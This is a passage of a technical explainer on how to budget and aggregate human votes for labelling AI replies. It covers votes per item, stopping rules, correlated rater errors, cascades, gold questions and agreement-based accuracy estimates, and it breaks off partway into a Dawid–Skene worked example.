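A developer who can afford 3,000 votes can buy one vote on each of 3,000 items or three on each of 1,000. Researchers began studying this choice when online work made votes cheap. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) collected labels from non-experts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These labels agreed closely with those of experts on all five language tasks they tried, including recognising emotions and judging how similar two words are.

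In the same year, Sheng and colleagues tested how repeated votes affect a trained model. They took 12 datasets with known labels, simulated raters who were right with probability p, and trained decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests. On a mushroom dataset with p = 0.6 and 100 examples, collecting more votes on those examples improved the model more than collecting new examples with one vote each. With p = 0.8 and only 50 examples, new examples helped more, because the labels on the original 50 soon became nearly perfect and further votes could not improve the model.

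The best number of votes per item depends on the price of the items. When an item cost three times as much as a vote and rater accuracy was 0.6, five votes per item beat one vote on every dataset except one, where they tied. At these prices an item costs 4 units with one vote and 8 with five, so the extra votes only halve the number of items a fixed budget can buy. Chatbot replies cost almost nothing to generate, which favours single votes. Questions that doctors have to write by hand cost much more, so collecting several votes on each can be worthwhile.

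These raters were simulated, with independent errors and the same accuracy on every item, and a decision tree is very different from a modern language model. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, similarly found that relabeling old images of handwritten digits helped more when the labels were noisier. For fine-tuning language models, however, Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues in which single votes on more examples did better at realistic levels of noise. They also cite a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues in which the better choice depended on the subject matter and the settings of the learning algorithm.

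Adding more data doesn't help if the data is poor enough. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million uncurated preference pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. The curation combined human and AI work, so the comparison didn't test the effect of extra votes.

Dorner and Hardt study how to distribute a fixed number of votes across the items in a test set to find out which of two classifiers is more accurate. A classifier here is any program that chooses between two answers, such as a reward model that picks the better of two replies. Dorner and Hardt prove that one vote per item is best if the total number of votes is large enough, and a numerical search through nearly five billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller totals.

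Labels with accuracy p shrink the measured gap between the two models to (2p − 1) times its true size. Taking the majority of three votes enlarges the measured gap by a factor of 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1.5. Spending the same votes on three times as many items makes the measurement more precise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. By this rough comparison, collecting one vote per item is better at every p.

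For example, suppose one reward model is right on 80% of pairs and another on 75%, the models' errors are independent, and each rater is right on 70%. With 3,000 pairs and one vote per pair, the better model has about a 97% chance of agreeing with more of the labels. With 1,000 pairs and three votes per pair, the chance is about 93%.

Single votes are a poor choice if the developer wants to know how accurate a model is rather than which model is better. Against these single votes, the 80% model would match the label only 62% of the time. She could correct for this only if she knew p. The theorem also requires that label errors aren't more common where the better model is right. This condition could fail for reward models. If raters mistake fluent but false replies for correct ones, and the worse model has learned to make the same mistake from their votes, the labels will agree with it where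 it is wrong.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using simulations based on seven datasets. It finds that for a fixed total number of votes, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison of two AI systems more reproducible than collecting fewer votes per item on more items. The two studies differ in what they measure, since Dorner and Hardt reduce each item to one right answer, while the simulations treat variation among raters as part of what the systems should be judged on. A developer needs more than one vote per item to check whether a model reproduces a 60 to 40 split among raters.

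The most recent evidence mostly favours spreading votes over more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measures how much each additional vote on an item helps to predict raters' answers in two datasets about emotions and one of dialogues. In each dataset, the second additional vote helped about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget of votes over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule, and none of the three datasets consists of preferences between chatbot replies.

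A developer who settles on one vote per pair still has to choose which pairs to label. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the best way to choose them when scoring language models on a budget. A pair should be more likely to get a vote if people tend to disagree about it, it strongly affects the scores, and it is cheap to label. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) finds that one method of choosing pairs works best when votes are scarce and another when they are practically unlimited.

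### Buying further votes only for split items

A developer can collect two votes per item and add a third only when the first two disagree. The labels are as accurate as with three votes each, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At p = 0.7, two raters disagree on 42% of items, so each item needs 2.42 votes on average, and 3,000 votes cover about 1,240 items instead of 1,000. Dorner and Hardt suggest that such a rule could make repeated votes more competitive for test sets. In the example with two reward models, the rule raises the chance of identifying the better one from 93% to about 95%, which is still below the 97% from single votes.

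A stronger rule is to keep buying pairs of votes until one answer leads by two. For 1,000 items and raters at 0.7, the expected numbers are:

| Round | Items still split | Votes bought | Items settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 580 |
| 2 | 420 | 840 | 244 |
| 3 | 176 | 352 | 102 |

After three rounds, the developer has collected 3,192 votes and settled 926 items, and 84.5% of those labels are right. Five votes on every item would have required 5,000 votes, and 83.7% of the labels would have been right. The remaining 74 items are tied, with three votes for each label, and she can send them to an expert or drop them.

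The rule uses the lead because, when raters are independent and equally accurate, nothing else about the votes affects how likely each answer is to be right. Each vote multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by p/(1 − p), and opposing votes cancel. At p = 0.7, a lead of two gives odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, if both answers were equally likely beforehand. Collecting votes until one answer leads by four takes about 9.3 votes per item on average and makes 96.7% of labels right, compared with 90.1% for a majority of nine votes on every item.

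Sheng and colleagues found that always relabeling the items with the most even percentage split did worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of votes. If each rater is correct with probability 0.6, an item with 600 votes against 400 has a nearly even split, although its label is practically certain. The rule keeps collecting votes on items like this, and it never returns to an item that the first three raters all labeled wrong, because their votes were unanimous.

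Estimating the chance that the current majority is wrong from the number of votes on each side gave better results. That chance is about 6% when the vote is three to none and 31% when it is two to one. Also accounting for the trained model's uncertainty about each item gave an average accuracy of 79.5% across the 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when votes went to all items in turn.

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a rule that stops collecting votes for an image once the estimated confidence in its label passes a threshold. With simulated raters and a limit of 15,000 votes, the rule labelled about 50% more images than a fixed number of votes per image in one setting and 23% more in another.

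A stopping rule should also allow for how common each answer is. In the earlier example, where 3.66% of replies were harmful and raters were right 80% of the time, a single "harmful" vote was correct only 13% of the time. A lead of two "harmful" votes raises this to 38%, three to 71% and four to 91%. A developer who stops after a single "harmless" vote, to save the remaining budget for replies that someone flagged, will miss the one in five harmful replies that get a "harmless" first vote, even though 99% of all replies with that first vote are harmless.

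## Finding the errors that raters share

More votes improve a label quickly only if raters' errors are independent, and raters can make the same mistake without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anything that affects several voters at once can correlate their answers, even in a secret ballot. It lists shared evidence, shared ways of thinking from a common language or method, and shared surroundings such as noise or heat.

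Raters can make the same errors because they share the same influences. They judge the same text, so a calm, tidy paragraph about mixing bleach and vinegar reassures all of them. They follow the same instructions and may work the same long shifts on the same upsetting material. On some projects they can see earlier votes, and some raters ask the same AI assistant for help.

When raters' errors share a cause, they are usually positively correlated. For example, if one rater misses the danger in a reply, this is some evidence that the reply is misleading, so the next rater is more likely to miss the danger too.

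### When a fifth of the items are misleading

Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on 80% of items. The other 20% have a misleading feature, and raters are right only 30% of the time on those. Within each kind of item, raters err independently. Their average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

Condorcet's formula still works for each kind of item separately. The majority vote of five raters is right on 99.1% of ordinary items and 16.3% of misleading ones, so it is right on 82.6% of all items (0.8 × 0.991 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.826).

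| Raters | Ordinary items | Misleading items | All items | All items, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.216 | 0.821 | 0.876 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.163 | 0.826 | 0.926 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.819 | 0.971 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

Paying for nine raters instead of five makes the labels slightly worse. Five raters already label nearly all the ordinary items correctly, so four more can add little. On misleading items, most raters miss the problem, and adding raters makes it less likely that those who notice it will happen to form a majority.

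The majority is still more accurate than one rater here, but that depends on how many items are misleading. With the same two accuracies, a very large panel is less accurate than a single rater once more than 25% of items are misleading. A panel of five is less accurate than a single rater once the share passes about 40%, even though each rater is still right on about 66% of items overall at that point.

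### How many independent raters a panel is worth

The correlation between two raters' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. To calculate it, record each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of one vote is v = p(1 − p) = 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716. The covariance of two votes is the variance of p across items, because the kind of item is all that links them:

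0.8 × (0.9 − 0.78)² + 0.2 × (0.3 − 0.78)² = 0.0576.

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives r ≈ 0.34.

Now take the share of n raters who are right. Its variance contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so it equals

[n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v] / n² = v × [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

If the raters were independent, a panel of size m would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

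m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

At r = 0.34, five raters are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and nine to about 2.4. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, or about 3, however many raters the developer hires. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for panels of AI judges.

AI judges provide the clearest measurements of shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. Each of the 1,000 pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, barely more than the best single model (71.8%), whereas nine independent judges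 with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels on these datasets are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because if most people misread an item, their misreading is treated as the correct answer and the people who got it right are counted as wrong. In the worked example, a developer who treated the majority of 100 raters as the truth would estimate p at 0.86 instead of 0.78 and r at 0.05 instead of 0.34. She would conclude that five raters were worth 4.1 independent ones, when they are worth 2.1.

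The effective number of raters is also a weaker guide to label accuracy than it seems. When the number of raters grows from five to nine, the effective number rises from 2.1 to 2.4, but accuracy falls from 0.826 to 0.819. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) explains that individual accuracy and pairwise correlation don't determine how often a majority is right. For three raters with an individual accuracy of 0.78 and a pairwise correlation of 0.34, the majority's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.68 to 0.89. It is 0.89 if all three raters err whenever the majority is wrong, and 0.68 if exactly two do. A developer therefore has to check the labels directly to know how accurate they are.

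### What the jury theorems still promise

Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can tolerate some correlation. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his result as a lower bound on the majority's accuracy. For equally accurate raters and an effective number m, the bound is

P(majority correct) ≥ (p − ½)² / [(p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/m].

The bound approaches 1 if m grows without limit, but that requires the average correlation to shrink towards zero as raters join. In the worked example, m stays below 3, so the bound stays below 0.58, far under the true 0.80. At p = 0.78, the panel must be worth about eight independent raters before the theorem guarantees that a majority beats one rater. Arrhenius and Markström note that the bound is often loose because it uses only pairwise correlations. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed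 a year later that when voters share a hidden source of information, a majority can still beat an individual under broad conditions, but its advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that larger groups can still be more reliable than smaller ones when common causes influence voters, but that even huge groups are fallible. If the facts that affect everyone are held fixed, including any misleading evidence, the remaining errors are plausibly independent. But it is then implausible that voters are right more often than wrong in every case, because some evidence misleads most people. They therefore assume only that cases where voters' accuracy is above one half by a given amount are at least as common as cases where it is below one half by the same amount. Under this assumption, adding voters never makes the majority less reliable, but its accuracy levels off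 below 1 if some cases mislead most voters.

The worked example violates even this weaker assumption, since p is 0.3 on a fifth of the items and 0.7 on none, so accuracy can peak at five raters. Oddly, if the feature were more misleading, accuracy would keep rising as raters were added. If p were 0.1 on those items, it would be 0.9 four times as often as 0.1, so the assumption would hold. Accuracy would then rise from 0.74 with one rater to 0.783 with three and 0.795 with five, towards the same limit of 0.80.

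### Long, confident and agreeable replies

A reply's length may mislead raters. *Does Style Matter?* (2024), by the team behind Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed chatbots, estimated how style affects votes when the chatbots are equally strong. Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold type. A reply longer by one standard deviation therefore wins about 56% of the time. A majority of five such voters would choose it 61% of the time, so majority voting strengthens a tendency that voters share.

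Longer replies may also be more useful, so the Arena figures don't show that voters were wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to estimate the chance that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

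Confident wording has a similar effect. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write replies of varying assertiveness and crowd workers mark the errors. Assertiveness skewed how often the workers perceived factual errors, so an assertive reply could look more accurate than it was.

Raters may also reward a reply for agreeing with the user. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views (reported in Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*). If a user writes that vinegar makes bleach safer, a reply that agrees has an advantage with every rater who doesn't know the claim is false.

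### What happens when raters see earlier votes

Suppose raters with p = 0.7 vote one after another on a yes-or-no question, each sees all the earlier votes, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the first two raters vote "harmless" and the third rater's private signal indicates harm, two signals outweigh her one. If she wants the best chance of being right, she votes "harmless" too. Everyone after her does the same for the same reason, so the label is settled once one answer leads by two votes.

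When raters can see earlier votes, later raters may repeat them instead of relying on their own judgment, which economists call an information cascade. The later votes are sincere but add no information. Under these conditions, a panel of nine is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% if the raters can't see each other's votes. A thousand raters would do no better than about 84.5%, because almost all of them would be repeating the first few.

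*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of a visible vote on a social news website. The researchers randomly gave some of 101,281 new comments one positive vote. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote for these comments, and their final ratings were 25% higher on average. Comments randomly given a negative vote did not end up with lower ratings, because other readers corrected it. Raters paid to judge replies may be more careful than casual readers, but they have more reason to worry about disagreeing with colleagues.

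A developer who already has votes cast in sequence can try to remove the influence of earlier votes on later ones. In *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) modelled votes in 120 communities on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. In their model, the chance of a positive vote depends on an answer's quality, its length compared with other answers, its position on the page and the share of positive votes already visible. They then estimated how people would have voted if every answer had been equally prominent and had started with balanced votes.

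Conformity varied between communities and was high in mathematical ones. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both an answer's earlier votes and the next vote, which is hard to guarantee. Since nobody knew the true quality of the answers, the team checked the results on real data against the judgement of another AI model, GPT-4o. Hiding earlier votes from raters is simpler than using this method.

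### Raters who ask the same AI assistant

If three of five raters copy their answers from the same AI assistant, the assistant's answer becomes the majority label, so the panel is exactly as accurate as the assistant. How often this happens depends on how many raters use an assistant.

The latest figures are for people who answer surveys. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a similar website aimed at academic researchers. All participants were in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%. The researchers' checks flagged 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants as using language models. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some of those answers may have come from a coordinated group.

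The samples are small. Four flagged people out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 19%, and the checks may have missed some people who used AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific said they used language models for open-ended questions. Marking a reply as harmful takes one click, so raters may have less reason to use AI than someone who has to write a paragraph. Raters have more reason to use it when they have to read a long report or justify their choice.

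If all raters who use an AI assistant copy the same one, its answers decide the majority vote in about one in 220 five-person panels when 8% of raters use an assistant. When 83.7% do, its answers decide the vote in 97% of panels.

Larger panels can correct the assistant's mistakes if few enough raters copy it. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which each voter follows an opinion leader with probability f and otherwise uses her own judgement, which is correct with probability p. When the leader is wrong, the share of correct votes in a very large group is (1 − f) × p, which is more than half only if f is below 1 − 1/(2p). This limit is 37.5% at p = 0.8 and 29% at p = 0.7. If the assistant's mistakes fall on items that also mislead people, p is lower on those items and less copying is enough to make the majority label wrong.

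Having raters use different assistants may not help much. Kohli found an average correlation of 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families.

### Tired and distressed raters

More votes can partly make up for tired raters who click at random, but not for those who all take the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer reply.

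Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that distress could similarly shift judgements, leading raters under sustained strain to prefer replies that immediately acknowledge and validate a user's feelings over replies that move on to practical help. If 20% of votes come from distressed raters, and distress raises their chance of choosing the validating reply by 15 percentage points, that reply's share of the vote rises by 3 points. Adding more raters won't remove this shift, even if one rater's distress is unrelated to another's.

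Shared working conditions would also reduce the effective number of raters. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters, which makes a shift harder to measure accurately.

These numbers are illustrative. The framework, in its version of September 30, 2026, proposes how to look for the bias but doesn't measure it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot replies. One of their five predictions is that the preference for validation grows with a rater's exposure to distressing content. Testing this prediction requires records that only the companies have.

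A planned pilot study would put 200 prompts to three training stages of one open model. It would test whether its measures of emotional style are reliable and distinguish distressing prompts from neutral ones, but it couldn't show that raters' distress caused a difference.

A developer with access to raters can test the hypothesis more directly by showing them some of the same pairs near the beginning and end of shifts, in random order, and checking whether their preferences change. She could also compare raters who have just labelled disturbing material with those who have just labelled neutral material, but deliberately distressing people for a test requires ethical review.

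### Checking the unanimous items

Developers tend to send split items to experts and trust the unanimous ones, so they can miss errors that raters share. In the worked example, five raters are unanimous on about 51% of items, and 6.6% of those labels are wrong. If the errors were independent and p were 0.78 on every item, only 0.2% would be wrong. Experts who relabeled 200 randomly chosen unanimous items would probably find about 13 errors in the worked example, and none if errors were independent and p were constant. Kohli's AI judges show the same pattern. They were wrong on 9.1% of unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

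The experts shouldn't see the raters' votes, which may influence them. They should also have time to look things up, because an expert who relies on the same first impression as the raters will repeat their mistake.

Next, the developer groups the errors by feature. She can compare the majority's accuracy on long and short replies, confident and hesitant ones, or replies with and without chemical instructions. If experts label 200 random items in the worked example, about 40 will have the misleading feature, and all but one or two of the 35 wrong majority labels will be among them. In practice she has to guess the feature first, and almost any small set of errors has something in common, so she should test her guess on new items before she changes the guidelines.

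She should also measure the correlation separately for each right answer, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) does for AI judgements. Suppose half of all replies are harmful, and raters are right on 95% of harmless replies and 65% of harmful ones, with independent errors within each group. Pooling the groups gives a correlation of 0.14, even though no feature of the replies is misleading the raters. The correlation arises because harmful replies are harder to label correctly, and more raters would improve the labels in both groups.

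Some tests for shared errors don't require an expert. In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) estimate the accuracy of three classifiers from how often they agree, assuming that their errors are independent. Four classifiers form four trios, and if the estimates from these trios conflict, the assumption must be wrong. The converse, that consistent estimates imply independent errors, is only a conjecture. It looks doubtful for raters who are all misled by the same cue equally often, because every trio would then show the same pattern of agreement and produce the same estimate.

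### Fixing shared errors

The easiest remedy is blind voting, in which each rater submits an answer before seeing anyone else's answer or a running total. The developer can also shuffle the items so that a reply's raters don't all reach it at the end of a shift. Neither step helps when the reply itself is misleading, because its raters all still read the same text.

Varied raters can help with shared errors. In the worked example, suppose two of the five raters know some chemistry and are right 90% of the time on misleading items too. The majority's accuracy on those items rises from 0.16 to 0.57, and its overall accuracy from 0.826 to 0.907. When both of these raters are right, the majority is right if at least one of the other three agrees with them.

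In theory, a majority vote can be even more accurate when raters' mistakes tend to fall on different items than when their mistakes are independent. Arrhenius and Markström give the extreme case, in which a bare majority is right on every item. If exactly three of five raters are right on each item, and those three are picked at random each time, each rater is only 60% accurate but the majority is always right.

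Real panels rarely come close to having independent errors, and raters who look different may still make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of AI model and instructions to judge labels for online products. The correlation between their errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and all 21 together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

Choosing judges by which items they get wrong works somewhat better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd of 32 in individual accuracy. They made the panels' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. For human raters, this suggests recruiting people who do well on the items the current panel gets wrong,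 even if they are less accurate overall.

A fact-checking tool addresses the cause directly. If a searchable list of dangerous household mixtures raised p on misleading items from 0.3 to 0.7, the majority vote of five raters would be right on 96.1% of all items. Raising p on ordinary items from 0.9 to 0.95 instead would give only 83.2%. Raters need to use the tool even when nothing looks wrong, because they see no reason to check the replies that mislead them. An error in the tool would mislead everyone who uses it, so the developer should first test it on items with known answers.

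### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

*A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can sometimes find the right answer when only a minority of raters know it. Each rater gives her own answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than the raters predicted on average.

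Suppose 20% of cleaning tips are harmful. If a tip is harmful, 30% of raters notice something wrong, and if it is harmless, 5% raise a false alarm. The raters know these rates, and each votes according to what she noticed. A rater who noticed something puts the chance of harm at

0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 60%.

She therefore expects 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20% of the others to vote "harmful". A rater who noticed nothing puts the chance of harm at about 16% and expects about 9% of the others to vote "harmful".

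If the tip is harmful, 30% of a large panel vote "harmful", but the average prediction of that share is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 9%, or about 12%. "Harmful" is more popular than predicted, so the method chooses it even though 70% of the panel voted against it. If the tip is harmless, 5% vote "harmful" and the average prediction is about 9%, so the method chooses "harmless". The method works here because every prediction is a mixture of the two possible shares, 30% and 5%, which puts the average prediction between them. The actual share of "harmful" votes is therefore above the average prediction for harmful tips and below it for harmless ones.

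Prelec and colleagues tested the method on general-knowledge questions, such as whether a given city is the capital of its US state, and on professional judgements of skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting.

The method needs more raters than most labelling projects have. With five raters in the example, a single "harmful" vote exceeds the average prediction. The method then catches 83% of harmful tips, compared with 16% for the majority, but it also marks 23% of harmless tips as harmful. Overall, it is right on 79% of tips, while the majority is right on 83%. A developer might still prefer the method if missing a harmful tip is much worse than rejecting a harmless one.

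The method also assumes that raters who see the danger know that others will miss it. If they instead think everyone has heard of chlorine gas and predict 90% "harmful" votes, the average prediction rises to about 33%. The actual share of "harmful" votes, 30%, is lower than that, so the method chooses "harmless". If no rater knows about chlorine gas, neither their votes nor their predictions contain the answer, and the developer has to get it from a chemist or a reference book.

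## Estimating each rater's accuracy and weighting the votes

A developer who has paid a chemist to judge 100 cleaning tips can reuse the answers to check her raters. She mixes the tips into their ordinary work and counts how many each rater gets right. Items like these, whose answers she already knows, are called gold questions. They let her estimate each rater's accuracy, p, without assuming anything about how the raters' errors are related.

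### How many gold questions to use

If a rater with accuracy p answers n gold questions, then about 95% of the time the share she gets right will lie within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. At p = 0.8, this margin is 18 percentage points with 20 gold questions, 10 points with 62 and 5 points with 246. Twenty questions are usually enough to tell such a rater from someone who clicks at random, but not from a colleague with an accuracy of 0.7.

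Rare answers need extra gold questions. If 3.66% of replies are harmful, as in the earlier example, 246 randomly chosen replies include about nine harmful ones, and the margin of error for a rater's accuracy on those nine is 26 percentage points. The developer should add more harmful replies to the gold questions and measure accuracy on harmful and harmless replies separately.

She also needs enough different gold questions. In the previous section's example, raters were right 90% of the time on ordinary items and 30% of the time on misleading ones, which made up a fifth of the items, so their average was 78%. If all of them answer the same 20 randomly drawn gold questions, typically four will be misleading, but chance could easily produce two or six, and the pool's average would then be 84% or 72%. Giving different raters different gold questions reduces this error, but hiring more raters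 to answer the same 20 doesn't.

Nobody will dispute gold questions with obvious answers, but they overstate how accurate raters are on the real work. If the developer in the example used only ordinary items, she would measure p at 0.9 and expect a majority of five to be right 99.1% of the time, when the true figure is 82.6%. Using a random sample of the real work, judged by experts with time to look things up, avoids this mistake.

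The gold answers may be wrong too. Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues point out in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2026) that expert labels are subject to the same human uncertainty as everyone else's. If 5% of gold answers are wrong at random, a rater with an accuracy of 0.8 will appear to have 0.77. If the expert makes the same mistakes as the raters, the raters will look more accurate than they are. Raters may also recognise gold questions and take more care over them, especially if a bonus depends on them.

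### What agreement implies about accuracy

Gold answers are often unavailable, as Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, note. Developers can then try to infer accuracy from how often raters agree. On a question with two possible answers, two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

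a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The equation has a second solution, 1 − p, so the developer has to assume that her raters are right more often than wrong.

In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, raters agreed with one another on about 73% of preference comparisons, which would imply an accuracy of 84%. In Anthropic's 2022 paper on HH, the company's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers on about 63%, which would imply an accuracy of about 75.5% if both groups were equally accurate. But the researchers may have been more accurate. If they were right 90% of the time, the same 63% agreement would imply that the crowdworkers were right only 66% of the time.

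The formula fails when raters share errors. In general, the agreement rate of two equally accurate raters is

a = p² + (1 − p)² + 2c,

where c is the covariance of their votes, calculated as in the previous section. In the example with misleading items, p is 0.78 and c is 0.0576, so the raters agree on 77.2% of items. A developer who assumed independence would calculate an accuracy of 0.87. She would then expect a majority of five to be right 98% of the time, instead of 82.6%.

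When c is positive, the formula still gives an upper limit on accuracy. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proved a limit that also covers questions with many answers and raters of unequal accuracy. They assume that a rater is at least as likely to be right when another rater is right. Two raters agree whenever both are right, and under this assumption that happens with a probability of at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of raters, including each rater paired with herself, gives

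average accuracy ≤ √(average agreement).

A rater always agrees with herself, so each self-pair counts as 1. For five raters who agree with one another 77.2% of the time, the average agreement is (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.772) / 25 = 0.818, and its square root, 0.904, is the upper limit on their average accuracy. Leaving out the self-pairs lowers the limit to 0.879, but that version can fail in small groups. For example, a rater who is always right and one who flips a coin agree half the time, which gives a limit of √0.5 ≈ 0.71, below their true average accuracy of 0.75.

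Xu and colleagues tested both versions with ten raters from Mechanical Turk, who named the most common colour or shape in computer-generated pictures. Average accuracy was 83.6% for colours and 54.2% for shapes, and both limits stayed above these averages. When one rater was right, another was also right 85.0% of the time for colours and 58.6% for shapes, which implies a correlation of only about 0.1. People probably have fewer reasons to be wrong on the same items when counting shapes than when judging fluent advice. Xu and colleagues recommend checking the assumption on a small set of items with known answers.

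In SNLI, a well-known dataset in which five raters per item decide how two sentences relate, raters agreed on about 77% of judgements. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is also well known, agreement was about 88% when the only categories were positive and negative, and about 44% with five levels from very negative to very positive. Both figures come from the same raters' scores, so much of the drop reflects the finer scale, although the two-category version also leaves out neutral sentences.

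Statistics that correct for chance agreement, such as the 0.24 in *Whose View of Safety?*, are no easier to convert into accuracy, because they depend on how common each answer is. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items. If half the items are harmful, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) is 0.36. If 3.66% are harmful, it is 0.07 with the same rater accuracy.

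### Adding a third rater

One agreement rate can't separate two unknown accuracies. Raters at 0.9 and 0.6 agree 58% of the time, and so do two raters at 0.7. A third rater resolves this. For each rater, let d = 2p − 1. If errors are independent, then for any two raters

2a − 1 = d₁ × d₂.

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of items and with Cleo on 58%, while Ben and Cleo agree on 52%. The products are 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.04 for Ben and Cleo. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives d² = 0.64 for Ana, so her d is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives Ben and Cleo an accuracy of 0.6 each.

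The estimate of Ana's accuracy is sensitive to small errors because Ben and Cleo are weak raters. Even with 10,000 shared items, their 52% agreement rate has a margin of error of one percentage point, which alone would allow Ana's accuracy to be anywhere from 0.83 to 1.

### The Dawid–Skene method, step by step

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that handles many raters and any number of possible answers, and the raters need not all label the same items. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) call it a milestone. The method estimates a confusion matrix for each rater, a table showing how likely she is to give each possible answer when a given answer is correct. For a yes-or-no question about harm, the table shows how often she recognises harmful replies and how often she recognises harmless ones.

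The raters' accuracy and the frequency of each answer are unknown at the start, so the method alternates between two steps. It uses its current estimates to calculate the probability of each answer for each item, then uses those probabilities to update the estimates. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose five raters judge ten replies:

| Replies | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve |
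|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmful |
| 4–6 | harmless | harmless | harmless | harmful | harmless |
| 7–9 | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmless |
| 10 | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmless | harmless |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that each rater is equally accurate on both kinds of reply and that both kinds are equally common. The developer starts from the majority labels. Ana and Ben each match them on nine replies, so the developer first estimates their accuracy at 0.9. Cleo, Dan and Eve each match them on seven, so their estimated accuracy is 0.7.

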